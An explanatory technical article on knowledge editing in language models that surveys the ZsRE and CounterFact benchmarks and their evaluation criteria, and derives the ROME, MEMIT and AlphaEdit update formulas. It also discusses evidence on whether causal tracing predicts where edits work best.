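# Training language models to be editable, and what knowledge-editing benchmarks measure

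## What is a knowledge edit, and what makes a model editable?

Knowledge editing means changing one fact in a trained language model without training the model again. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It learns facts as a by-product. A model that predicts text about France well, for example, will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The model stores such facts in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in separate records. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) write in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* that each fact is spread over many weights and each weight can affect many facts. This makes editing a model harder than editing a database, where a fact can be changed by overwriting one cell.

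Most research looks for better ways to edit a model that has already been trained. Another question is whether training can make a model easier to edit, and how much that would weaken its other abilities. Both approaches need a definition of a successful edit, and finding one is a large part of the problem.

### Why a wrong fact is hard to correct

Some facts in a model are wrong from the start, because the training text had an error or the network filled a gap incorrectly, and others become outdated. Zhu and colleagues gave the example of a model that completes "The marathon world record is held by" with Eliud Kipchoge. That was correct in 2020, but Kelvin Kiptum broke the record in 2023, and a model from 2020 will still name Kipchoge.

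The thorough way to correct a fact in a model is to correct the training text and train again. This is expensive, and someone would have to find every sentence in an enormous unstructured corpus that bears on the fact. Zhu and colleagues also argue that after retraining, accuracy on the corrected facts should on average only match accuracy on all the others. If a model gets 60% of such facts right, it will learn about 60% of the corrections.

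Plain fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing training on a few sentences that state the new fact, takes much less compute. The model reliably learns the new fact, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiments its accuracy on facts they had not meant to change fell almost to zero. Nothing in the training objective protects those other facts, so training on the new sentences can change the weights in ways that erase them. This failure is called catastrophic forgetting. In the group's preliminary runs, mixing unchanged facts into the training batches did not solve the problem.

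Retrieval leaves the weights alone and puts a document with the right answer into the model's input. The old fact is still in the weights, so the model can fall back on it whenever the search step fails to find the document. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, don't count retrieval as a form of editing for that reason. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, also cite evidence that a model's predictions do not always change to match the prompt. The first objection still holds, but the second has probably lost some force because its evidence comes from models far weaker than today's.

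### One edit and four ways to test it

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and an edit as a change of object: (subject, relation, old object → new object), or $(s, r, o \to o^*)$ for short. A standard example concerns the French film actress Danielle Darrieux:

(Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French → English)

The new fact is deliberately false, so if the model starts to answer "English", the edit is the only plausible cause. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) distinguish modifying a fact the model already has from injecting a fact it never had. The Darrieux edit is a modification, so the new answer has to replace the old one.

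*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) includes the full test record for this edit, which shows how the usual criteria work in practice.

*Edit success*, also called efficacy or reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt. In the Darrieux example, the model should now complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English".

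*Generalization* is edit success on rewordings. The record has two rewordings, each placed after irrelevant text. One begins "Shayna does this and Yossel goes still and dies" and continues "Danielle Darrieux, a native". An edit that works only when the original wording opens the text will fail this test.

*Specificity*, or locality, is the degree to which an edit leaves the model's behaviour on unrelated inputs unchanged. The record lists ten prompts about other native speakers of French, including Montesquieu, Léon Blum and Michel Rocard. The edited model should still answer "French" for all of them.

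Cohen and colleagues define the *ripple effects* of an edit as the other facts a model would have to add, modify or delete to match the world after the edit. If an edit changes Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the language family of her mother tongue should change from Romance to Germanic, but her birthplace should stay the same.

These categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. The record includes the prompt "Where Danielle Darrieux is from, people speak the language of", which its makers meant as a starting point for free text. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) lists the same prompt as a paraphrase of the edit. It is not a paraphrase, because a child can grow up in France with English as her mother tongue. A model that answers "French" may therefore be consistent with the edit and still be marked wrong.

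Papers also define these criteria differently. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines generality to include both rewordings and questions whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, which most benchmarks test separately. Mitchell and colleagues similarly define the *scope* of an edit as every input whose correct answer the edit changes. They note that the hard cases lie near the edge of this scope, where an input looks related but isn't, or is related in a way that takes a step of reasoning to see. Separating rewordings from logical consequences is more useful for interpreting results, because an editor can do very well on rewordings and badly on consequences.

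### The two standard datasets

ZsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, is an older question-answering dataset that editing researchers adopted. A sample question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", and the edit's target is the true answer, 1958. The record for this edit also includes one rewording of the question and one unrelated question, about when the Wave Hill walk-off (a strike in Australia) ended.

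The unrelated question is drawn at random from the dataset, so it is a weak test of damage. An edit about a Swiss tank is far more likely to spoil other facts about tanks than a randomly drawn fact such as the date of a strike. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran seven editors on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model got 24.2% of the unrelated questions right before any edit and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards, depending on the editor.

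The same group built CounterFact, the source of the Darrieux record, to address that weakness. It has 21,919 records, each with a false new fact. To find test prompts for specificity, Meng and colleagues searched the public knowledge base Wikidata for other subjects that share the fact's *old* object. They reasoned that the model represents these subjects similarly and that an edit will affect them first. One record, phrased as the question "What is the twin city of Lyon?", changes the answer from Beirut to Manila. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) prints that record, so the dataset is still in use. But the paper uses "neighborhood prompts" to mean follow-up prompts about Lyon itself, whereas Meng and colleagues use the term for prompts about other subjects. Specificity scores from different papers may therefore measure different things, and comparing them requires checking the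 prompts as well as the column headings.

CounterFact scores a model by comparing two probabilities. An edit succeeds if the model now gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, and a neighbour passes if the old object is still more probable than the new one. An edit from "French" to "English" can therefore succeed even if "English" is not the model's most likely next word.

### Where an editor can intervene

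Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers: 48 in GPT-2 XL, 28 in the six-billion-weight GPT-J. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and every layer updates the hidden state at every token position by adding two things to it. The attention block adds information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward block, which papers also call the MLP, works on one position at a time: it multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. In symbols, the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

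$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the attention block's contribution and $m$ the feed-forward block's. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. For the Darrieux prompt, "French" should come out near the top.

An editor is a procedure that carries out an edit request by changing part of the model or something around it. Most editors belong to one of five families.

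- Constrained fine-tuning, which Zhu and colleagues introduced for this purpose, trains on the new fact alone but forbids the weights to move further than a set distance from their old values.
- Locate-then-edit methods, such as Meng and colleagues' ROME and its successor MEMIT, pick a layer and token position thought to hold the fact and rewrite feed-forward weights there.
- Trained editors, such as MEND, use a second network (a hypernetwork) that has learned from many example edits how to turn a request into a weight change.
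- Add-on memories leave the original weights alone and store edits beside them: SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues, keeps edits as text and hands matching questions to a small separate model; GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), keeps a detachable codebook of keys, each with a replacement for a hidden state that falls close to it; and WISE (2024) routes questions to an edited copy of some feed-forward weights.
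- Edits in the prompt put the new fact in front of the question, often after worked examples, as in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), where a string of other invented mother tongues precedes the Darrieux edit.

Meng and colleagues' results on GPT-J show why no single criterion is enough. The figures are the percentages of CounterFact tests passed across 2,000 records. Both versions of fine-tuning changed only one layer.

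| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The four editors have almost the same edit success, and plain fine-tuning scores highest. It does so by applying the new answer nearly everywhere, including to about nine in ten neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning spares the neighbours but misses half of the rewordings. The unedited model in the first row already "succeeds" on 16% of edits and fails 17% of the specificity tests, so neither scale runs from 0 to 100 in practice. ROME does very well on this test, which its own inventors designed. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such scores, and *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) calls the field's success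 illusory.

### Improving the editor or changing the model

Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, write editing as a function that takes a starting model and a desired input-output pair and returns an edited model:

$$f_e = \mathrm{KE}(f_0, x_e, y_e)$$

Two parts of that expression can be improved, the procedure KE and the model $f_0$. All five families keep $f_0$ fixed and look for a better KE, and the 2026 definition of editing quoted above even starts with a frozen model. One can also change $f_0$ itself, through its training or its architecture, before anyone knows which facts will need correcting.

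The second option is older. Mazzia and colleagues trace the problem to a 2020 paper by Sinitsin and colleagues, whose method, Editable Training, prepares a network during training so that a few later gradient steps can fix an error. The field then moved towards fixed models, probably because few research groups can afford to pretrain a large model and a method for existing models is useful at once. Trained editors are a borderline case. Mitchell and colleagues point out that most of them need fresh training for every new model, but this training does not change the model itself, so they belong with the first option.

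Changing a model's architecture does not by itself make the model easier to correct. Zhu and colleagues tested Facts as Experts, a transformer with an explicit table of facts that can be edited by hand, and found that it was not necessarily easier to modify than an ordinary transformer. Its weights had memorized the same facts during training, so the old fact in the weights contradicted the new entry in the table.

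Evidence suggests that a model's editability depends on which editor is used. *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applied the same editors to GPT-J and to Vicuna-7B, a model of similar size. With ROME, Vicuna recalled 99.7% of the edited facts and GPT-J 88.3%. Under constrained fine-tuning, the order reversed: Vicuna recalled 21.7% and GPT-J 46.9%. The dataset contains only facts that GPT-J could recall before editing, which somewhat favours GPT-J, but this applies to both editors and is unlikely to explain the reversal. Uneven tuning of the editors might explain it.

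A model's lead on one test can also disappear on another. Vicuna's eleven-point lead over GPT-J in recall did not carry over when Zhong and colleagues asked questions that need the edited fact as one step in a chain, such as who is married to the British Prime Minister after an edit has replaced the Prime Minister. After ROME edits, GPT-J's accuracy on these questions fell from 40.5% to 7.4%, and Vicuna's fell from 30.2% to 6.9%.

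Rankings of editors are just as fragile. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues changed CounterFact's specificity test by putting the edited statement before each neighbour prompt, so that "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" comes before the question about Montesquieu. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored best on the original test, leaving 82% of neighbours intact, compared with 79% for constrained fine-tuning. On the altered test, MEMIT left 40% intact and constrained fine-tuning left 54%. The harder prompt explains part of the fall, since the unedited model also dropped from 83% to 63%, but it does not explain the change in ranking.

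Editability is how reliably, and with how few side effects, a given editor can change a given model, as measured by a given test. Anyone who claims that a new training method makes models more editable has to compare the resulting model with an ordinary one, using the same editor and test, and report how the method affected the model's other abilities. A gain that appears only with the editor used in training is still useful, but is a narrower result.

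## How do locate-then-edit methods rewrite a fact?

Much of the evidence on editability comes from locate-then-edit methods, which pick a layer and a token position, then solve an equation for new weights in that layer. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing; Meng and colleagues, 2022) established this approach. Its successors MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed the equation but kept most of the method. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a table of learned vectors that the model looks up by short sequences of input tokens.

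### Causal tracing

To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenters save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the vectors themselves, so the model mostly loses track of what the subject is.
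3. In the restored run the noise stays, but they reset one hidden state, at one layer and one token, to its clean value and let the computation continue from there.

If resetting a state restores the answer "Seattle", that state carried information the answer depends on. The state's indirect effect is how much the probability of the right answer rises from the second run to the third.

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Resetting one hidden state at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of the lost percentage points. States just before the answer also had large effects, as expected, but the earlier site was a new finding. Most of the effect at that site seems to come from feed-forward blocks. Restoring their outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points,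 compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues got those last two figures by restoring ten consecutive layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference. This is slightly at odds with ROME, which writes the whole fact into one layer. They justify editing one layer with the conjecture that later layers read only the sum of what the middle layers add, so any one middle layer could supply the entire change.

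The decisive token is usually, but not always, the last token of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, it is "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters and "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18, near the centre of the feed-forward effect found by tracing. In tests of many combinations of layer and token, edits generalized best at layer 18 and the last subject token. This supports the choice on average, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) questions whether tracing is a good guide to where an edit will work.

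### From a fact to a key and a value

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector $k$, which has 6,400 entries in GPT-2 XL. ROME changes only the second matrix, $W$, which turns $k$ into the block's output, a vector $v$ with 1,600 entries in the same model.

Meng and colleagues treat the matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s. Such a memory stores pairs of keys $k$ and values $v$ so that $Wk \approx v$ for each pair. The key identifies a subject, and the value encodes information about it. To change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, ROME edits $W$ so that her key maps to a different value.

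To get the *key*, the editor runs the model on text that ends with her name and records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token. This vector varies with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over twenty short random prefixes that the model generated. Without the prefixes, the harmonic mean of edit success, generalization and specificity on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

*The value.* No formula gives the vector that means "her mother tongue is English", so ROME searches for one. It freezes all the weights, replaces the layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent for up to 20 steps to minimize

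$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left[o^* \mid x_j + p\right] \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\;\|\;P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $p$ is the edited prompt, the $x_j$ are random prefixes and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term raises the probability of the new answer, "English". The second penalizes any difference from the unedited model's predictions after $p'$, "Danielle Darrieux is a". This is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where a subject turns into another kind of thing. In one of their samples, a model edited by constrained fine-tuning to place Liberty Island in Scotland then described it as a university campus. The result of the search is the target value $v^*$.

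The model processes text from left to right, so the vector at "Darrieux" cannot depend on the words after her name, and the averaging removes most of the influence of the words before it. The key therefore represents Darrieux but not the relation being edited, her mother tongue, which enters only through $v^*$. After the edit, the layer will produce something close to $v^*$ wherever her name appears, whether the question is about her language, her birthplace or her films. The edit must therefore preserve the model's other information about her, and the only explicit safeguard is the single prompt "Danielle Darrieux is a".

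### Solving for the new weights

ROME now has a key $k$ and a target $v^*$, and needs a matrix $W'$ that satisfies $W'k = v^*$ while disturbing other keys as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys the layer already serves and the columns of $V$ their values. The problem is

$$\text{minimize } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } W'k = v^*$$

This is ordinary least squares with one exact constraint. Meng and colleagues assume that the old matrix already solved the problem without the constraint, which means $WKK^T = VK^T$. They then introduce a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint and minimize

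$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^T (W'k - v^*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero gives $W'KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k^T$. Subtracting the equation for the old matrix removes $V$, and with $C = KK^T$ what remains is

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k^T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^T$$

Substituting this into $W'k = v^*$ fixes $\Lambda$, and the full update is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

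The change is a column vector times a row vector, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

The result doesn't require pretraining to have left $W$ at an optimum, an assumption that looks doubtful. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) writes the first part of the problem as $\|W'K - WK\|$, the distance between the new matrix's outputs and the old one's. $W$ fits the old outputs perfectly by definition, so the same formula follows.

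Nobody has a list of the keys a model serves, but the formula needs only the summary matrix $C$. ROME estimates it by running Wikipedia text through the model and averaging $kk^T$ over the tokens. (The scale of $C$ cancels out of the formula, so an average serves as well as a sum.)

The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key $q$, the output changes by

$$W'q - Wq = (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{k^T C^{-1} q}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

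The edit shifts the output for every key $q$ along the same line as the output for the edited key $k$. The size of the shift, as a fraction of the shift for $k$, measures how similar $q$ is to $k$, using $C$ to give less weight to directions common among ordinary keys.

### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose keys and values have two entries each, $W$ is the identity matrix, and the layer serves three ordinary keys: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Summing $kk^T$ over them gives

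$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edit should make the key $k = (1,0)$ return $v^* = (0,1)$. Then $v^* - Wk = (-1,1)$, $C^{-1}k = (\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3})$ and $k^TC^{-1}k = \tfrac{2}{3}$, so the update is

$$W' - W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares it with a cruder update that replaces $C$ with the identity matrix. This update also satisfies the constraint but ignores the ordinary keys.

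| Key | Output before | After ROME's update | After the update that ignores $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |

ROME's update doesn't change the output for the key $(1,2)$, because that key's similarity to $k$ under $C^{-1}$ is zero. The key $(1,1)$ has a similarity of one half, so its output moves half as far as the output for $k$, while the cruder update moves it the full distance.

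Using $C$ minimizes the summed squared change over the three ordinary keys, here reducing it from 4 to 3, but some leaks remain. It halves the change in the output for $(1,1)$, but also changes the output for $(0,1)$, which the cruder update leaves unchanged. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so most pairs of keys can be nearly unrelated, but edits will still leak between subjects that the model represents similarly, such as those in CounterFact's neighbour prompts.

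### MEMIT: many edits at once

ROME makes one edit at a time, and its inventors meant it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, turned it into a method for thousands of edits, MEMIT. They replaced the exact constraint with a second error term. Stack the new keys into a matrix $K_1$ and their target values into $V_1$, and write $K_0$ for the ordinary keys. MEMIT minimizes

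$$\lambda\,\|(W + \Delta)K_0 - WK_0\|^2 + \|(W + \Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The first term preserves old outputs and the second stores the new ones. With $C_0 = \lambda K_0K_0^T$ (in practice $\lambda$ times an average over sampled keys), the solution is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as two versions of a single objective. ROME imposes the new fact as an exact constraint, while MEMIT uses a least-squares penalty. For a single edit at a single layer, the two updates point in the same direction, but MEMIT's is shorter. In the toy case with $\lambda = 1$, MEMIT moves the edited key's output from $(1,0)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$, only 40% of the way, and the leak to $(1,1)$ shrinks in proportion. The weight $\lambda$ controls this tradeoff between completing the edit and limiting the leak. As Meng and colleagues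 raised $\lambda$ on GPT-J, specificity rose while edit success and generalization fell. The combined score peaked at around $\lambda = 10{,}000$, though they used 15,000.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first searches for a target hidden state at layer 8, much as ROME searches for $v^*$. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3, which gets a sixth of the required change. Layer 4 gets a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 gets the whole remainder. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after each step because changing one layer alters the inputs to the layers above. Editing several layers gave better results than editing one, while editing late layers or attention blocks gave considerably worse results.

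MEMIT took 7.4 hours on one GPU to store 10,000 facts in GPT-J, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME, 29 minutes for fine-tuning and 98 seconds for the trained editor MEND. The gradient searches took nearly all of MEMIT's time, but they could run in parallel. Meng and colleagues also tested MEMIT on real updates, inserting the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J within a week of the vote, with 100% edit success and 94% generalization.

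### AlphaEdit: changing only unused directions

MEMIT's objective has two terms, and reducing one can increase the other. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that earlier methods gave too little weight to preservation, so damage builds up over successive batches of edits. They remove this trade-off by restricting the update so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Then $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$, and the preserved outputs don't change, however large $\Delta$ is.

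To get such an update, AlphaEdit splits $K_0K_0^T$ into its eigenvectors. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction that no preserved key uses. AlphaEdit collects these directions as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$ and forms the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^T$, which removes every other component from an update. It then drops the preservation term and solves for the best projected update:

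$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T P\,\big(K_pK_p^T P + K_1K_1^T P + I\big)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

$K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits so that new edits don't overwrite them. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large updates. Fang and colleagues compute $P$ once per edited layer and reuse it for every later edit.

AlphaEdit can't make the edit in the toy case because the three ordinary keys span the whole plane, which leaves no unused direction and makes $P$ zero. Real layers come close to the same problem. Fang and colleagues describe $K_0$ as 100,000 keys, far more than the 16,384 dimensions of a key in GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT depend on ordinary keys filling the space, since otherwise their formulas can require inverting a matrix that has no inverse. AlphaEdit needs part of the same space to be empty, so Fang and colleagues count every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. The directions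 they edit are therefore rarely used rather than unused, and the guarantee holds only approximately.

It also covers only the keys in the sample. On Llama 3 8B, 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit lowered specificity on CounterFact from 89.5% to 67.9%. Even so, that was the best result among the editors in the AlphaEdit paper's main comparison.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code and closely matched the original edit success, generalization and specificity. They also tested other model families, where edit success on CounterFact reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% on Gemma-2 2B. They suggest that this is because Gemma-2 normalizes the feed-forward block's output, which rescales the planned change before it reaches the hidden state. If they are right, a small architectural choice determines whether this whole family of methods can edit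 a model. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that result is less informative because the unedited model already "succeeded" on 46% of edits, compared with 8–22% for the other models, which points to a fault in the measurement.

The original derivations of ROME and MEMIT both include a term that protects old knowledge, although Suresh and Hariharan describe the methods as having none. AlphaEdit differs by placing a near-hard limit on the update instead of using a weighted penalty.

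### The cost of summarizing ordinary keys

None of these methods trains the model, but each needs the summary matrix for every layer it edits. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT originally precomputed about 44 million key vectors per edited layer. (The MEMIT paper gives 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, which is consistent with that figure if each sample is about 440 tokens long.) The precomputation took 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 hours for Llama-2-7B on a single GPU, and anyone editing a new model had to repeat it.

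Most of that work turned out to be unnecessary. MEMIT's formula inverts a matrix, which is possible as long as the old and new keys together include as many independent vectors as a key has entries (6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J). Gupta and colleagues found that editing suffered at this minimum. With twice as many vectors, less than 0.1% of the original number, results on both models nearly matched the full computation, and precomputation took seconds. Llama-2-7B needed about 0.25% for reliable results, apparently because its keys are more similar to one another. Gupta and colleagues tested only single edits and single batches, so a small sample may still be too crude for a long sequence of edits.

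### The original scores

Each method looked close to solved when it appeared. These are the inventors' own CounterFact results, in percent.

| Method | Model | Edits | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (2022) | GPT-2 XL | one at a time | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| MEMIT (2022) | GPT-J | 10,000 in one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| AlphaEdit (2024) | Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

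The rows trace the history of these methods but can't be used to rank them, because they come from different models and increasingly difficult conditions. Each new method beat its predecessor mainly in the setting it was designed for. After 10,000 consecutive edits to GPT-J, ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, which is chance level on a test that compares two answers. MEMIT's edit success under AlphaEdit's conditions was 65.7% on Llama 3, but on GPT-J it reached 98.6%, close to AlphaEdit's 99.8%. Long sequences of edits remained a problem. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) documents the decline for ROME and MEMIT, and Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's scores had dropped sharply by 5,000 edits.

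### What the objective leaves out

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write the objective that many of these methods share as

$$\sum_{i} \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \|\Delta k_j\|^2$$

where $m_i$ is the target value for edit $i$ and the $k_j$ are keys to preserve. An update scores well if one layer gives the right output at the subject's last token and ordinary keys barely move. The formula contains nothing about what the rest of the model does with that output.

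The search for the target value fills part of this gap, but it accepts any vector that makes "English" likely after a few wordings of one prompt. Such a vector need not resemble the one the model would have had if Darrieux had grown up speaking English. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* argues that the search tends to find shortcuts, and reports that edited models also answer "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". This is unsurprising given how the key works, because "is not" comes after the name and cannot affect the value stored there.

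The objective also doesn't include other facts that should change along with the edited one. Even the reverse of a fact needs its own edit. After an edit to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple", the key for Tim Cook returns a new value, but "The CEO of Apple is" has a different subject and therefore a different key.

The preservation term also gives neighbours little protection. It averages over ordinary text, from which Meng and colleagues sampled every kind of token, not only names. The Darrieux edit is most likely to spoil the mother tongue stored for neighbours such as Montesquieu or Léon Blum, but their keys make up a tiny share of that average. An edit that ruins ten such facts therefore adds almost nothing to the term if the outputs for common words stay the same.

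Tying keys to subjects also causes a problem when one batch contains several edits to the same subject. Suppose someone uses MEMIT to change both Darrieux's mother tongue and her birthplace in one batch. The two edits have almost the same key but different target values, so the least-squares solution is a compromise between them. "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", the MEMIT paper, filters out only direct contradictions, where two edits give different objects for the same subject and relation. CounterFact would rarely expose the problem, because it has almost as many subjects as records, but someone correcting several facts about one person or company would run into it immediately.

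## Does knowing where a fact is stored tell us where to edit?

Locate-then-edit methods assume that an edit should work best in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. In support of this, Meng and colleagues found that the layers with the strongest average tracing effects also have some of the best average editing results. Researchers still choose layers this way. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), for example, edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, where tracing shows the widest gap between feed-forward and attention blocks, although it also compares eight ranges of layers by testing edits in each.

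The layer where tracing locates facts and the best layer to edit can match on average even if tracing is no guide to where any particular fact should be edited. If tracing puts Darrieux's mother tongue at layer 3 and the location of the Space Needle at layer 18, the best layer to edit should also be earlier for the first fact than for the second. Checking this requires comparing the two layers for each fact.

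### A test on 652 facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues made that comparison in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly and computed two numbers for each fact at each layer they tested. One is the tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that comes back when they restore the feed-forward outputs of five adjacent layers:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p(o \mid \text{noise, restored}) - p(o \mid \text{noise})}{p(o \mid \text{clean}) - p(o \mid \text{noise})}$$

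They took the largest such effect over all tokens. The other number, the rewrite score, is how far an edit at that layer raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(o^*) - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

If the inference were right, the two numbers would rise together. Their correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still rewrite them at layer 6.

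Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicts the rewrite score. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

Those last figures are weaker evidence than they seem. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failed edits at layer 28, and tracing had little left to explain. But the result also held for generalization, where scores vary more. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in generalization after ROME edits, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points. The result also held on ZsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect the location to matter.

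### Changing the task to suit tracing

Tracing might be a good guide to other tasks even if it is a poor guide to replacing a fact. Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, each with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of constrained fine-tuning. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J completes with "Spain". The last column gives the most additional variance in rewrite score that tracing explained, beyond the choice of layer, with any of the four editors.

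| Task | What the edit does | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the standard task) | Makes the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Makes it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Makes "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Makes "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Makes it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

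There was some link between where tracing located a fact and where editing worked, but only in fact forcing, and mainly with constrained fine-tuning. Fact forcing is almost identical to the tracing experiment, with the same noisy input and goal, and has little practical use. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer works better than using tracing to choose the layer. The lack of a link in fact erasure is the most surprising result, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with deleting it.

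### What tracing might still be good for

Defenders of tracing usually say that it serves a different purpose from editing, and Hase and colleagues largely accept this. Tracing finds the hidden states that carry a fact while the model answers, whereas an editor needs to know where a change to the weights will most reliably change the answer. The two places can differ because a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find their own hypothesis a little odd because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that where information enters should matter.

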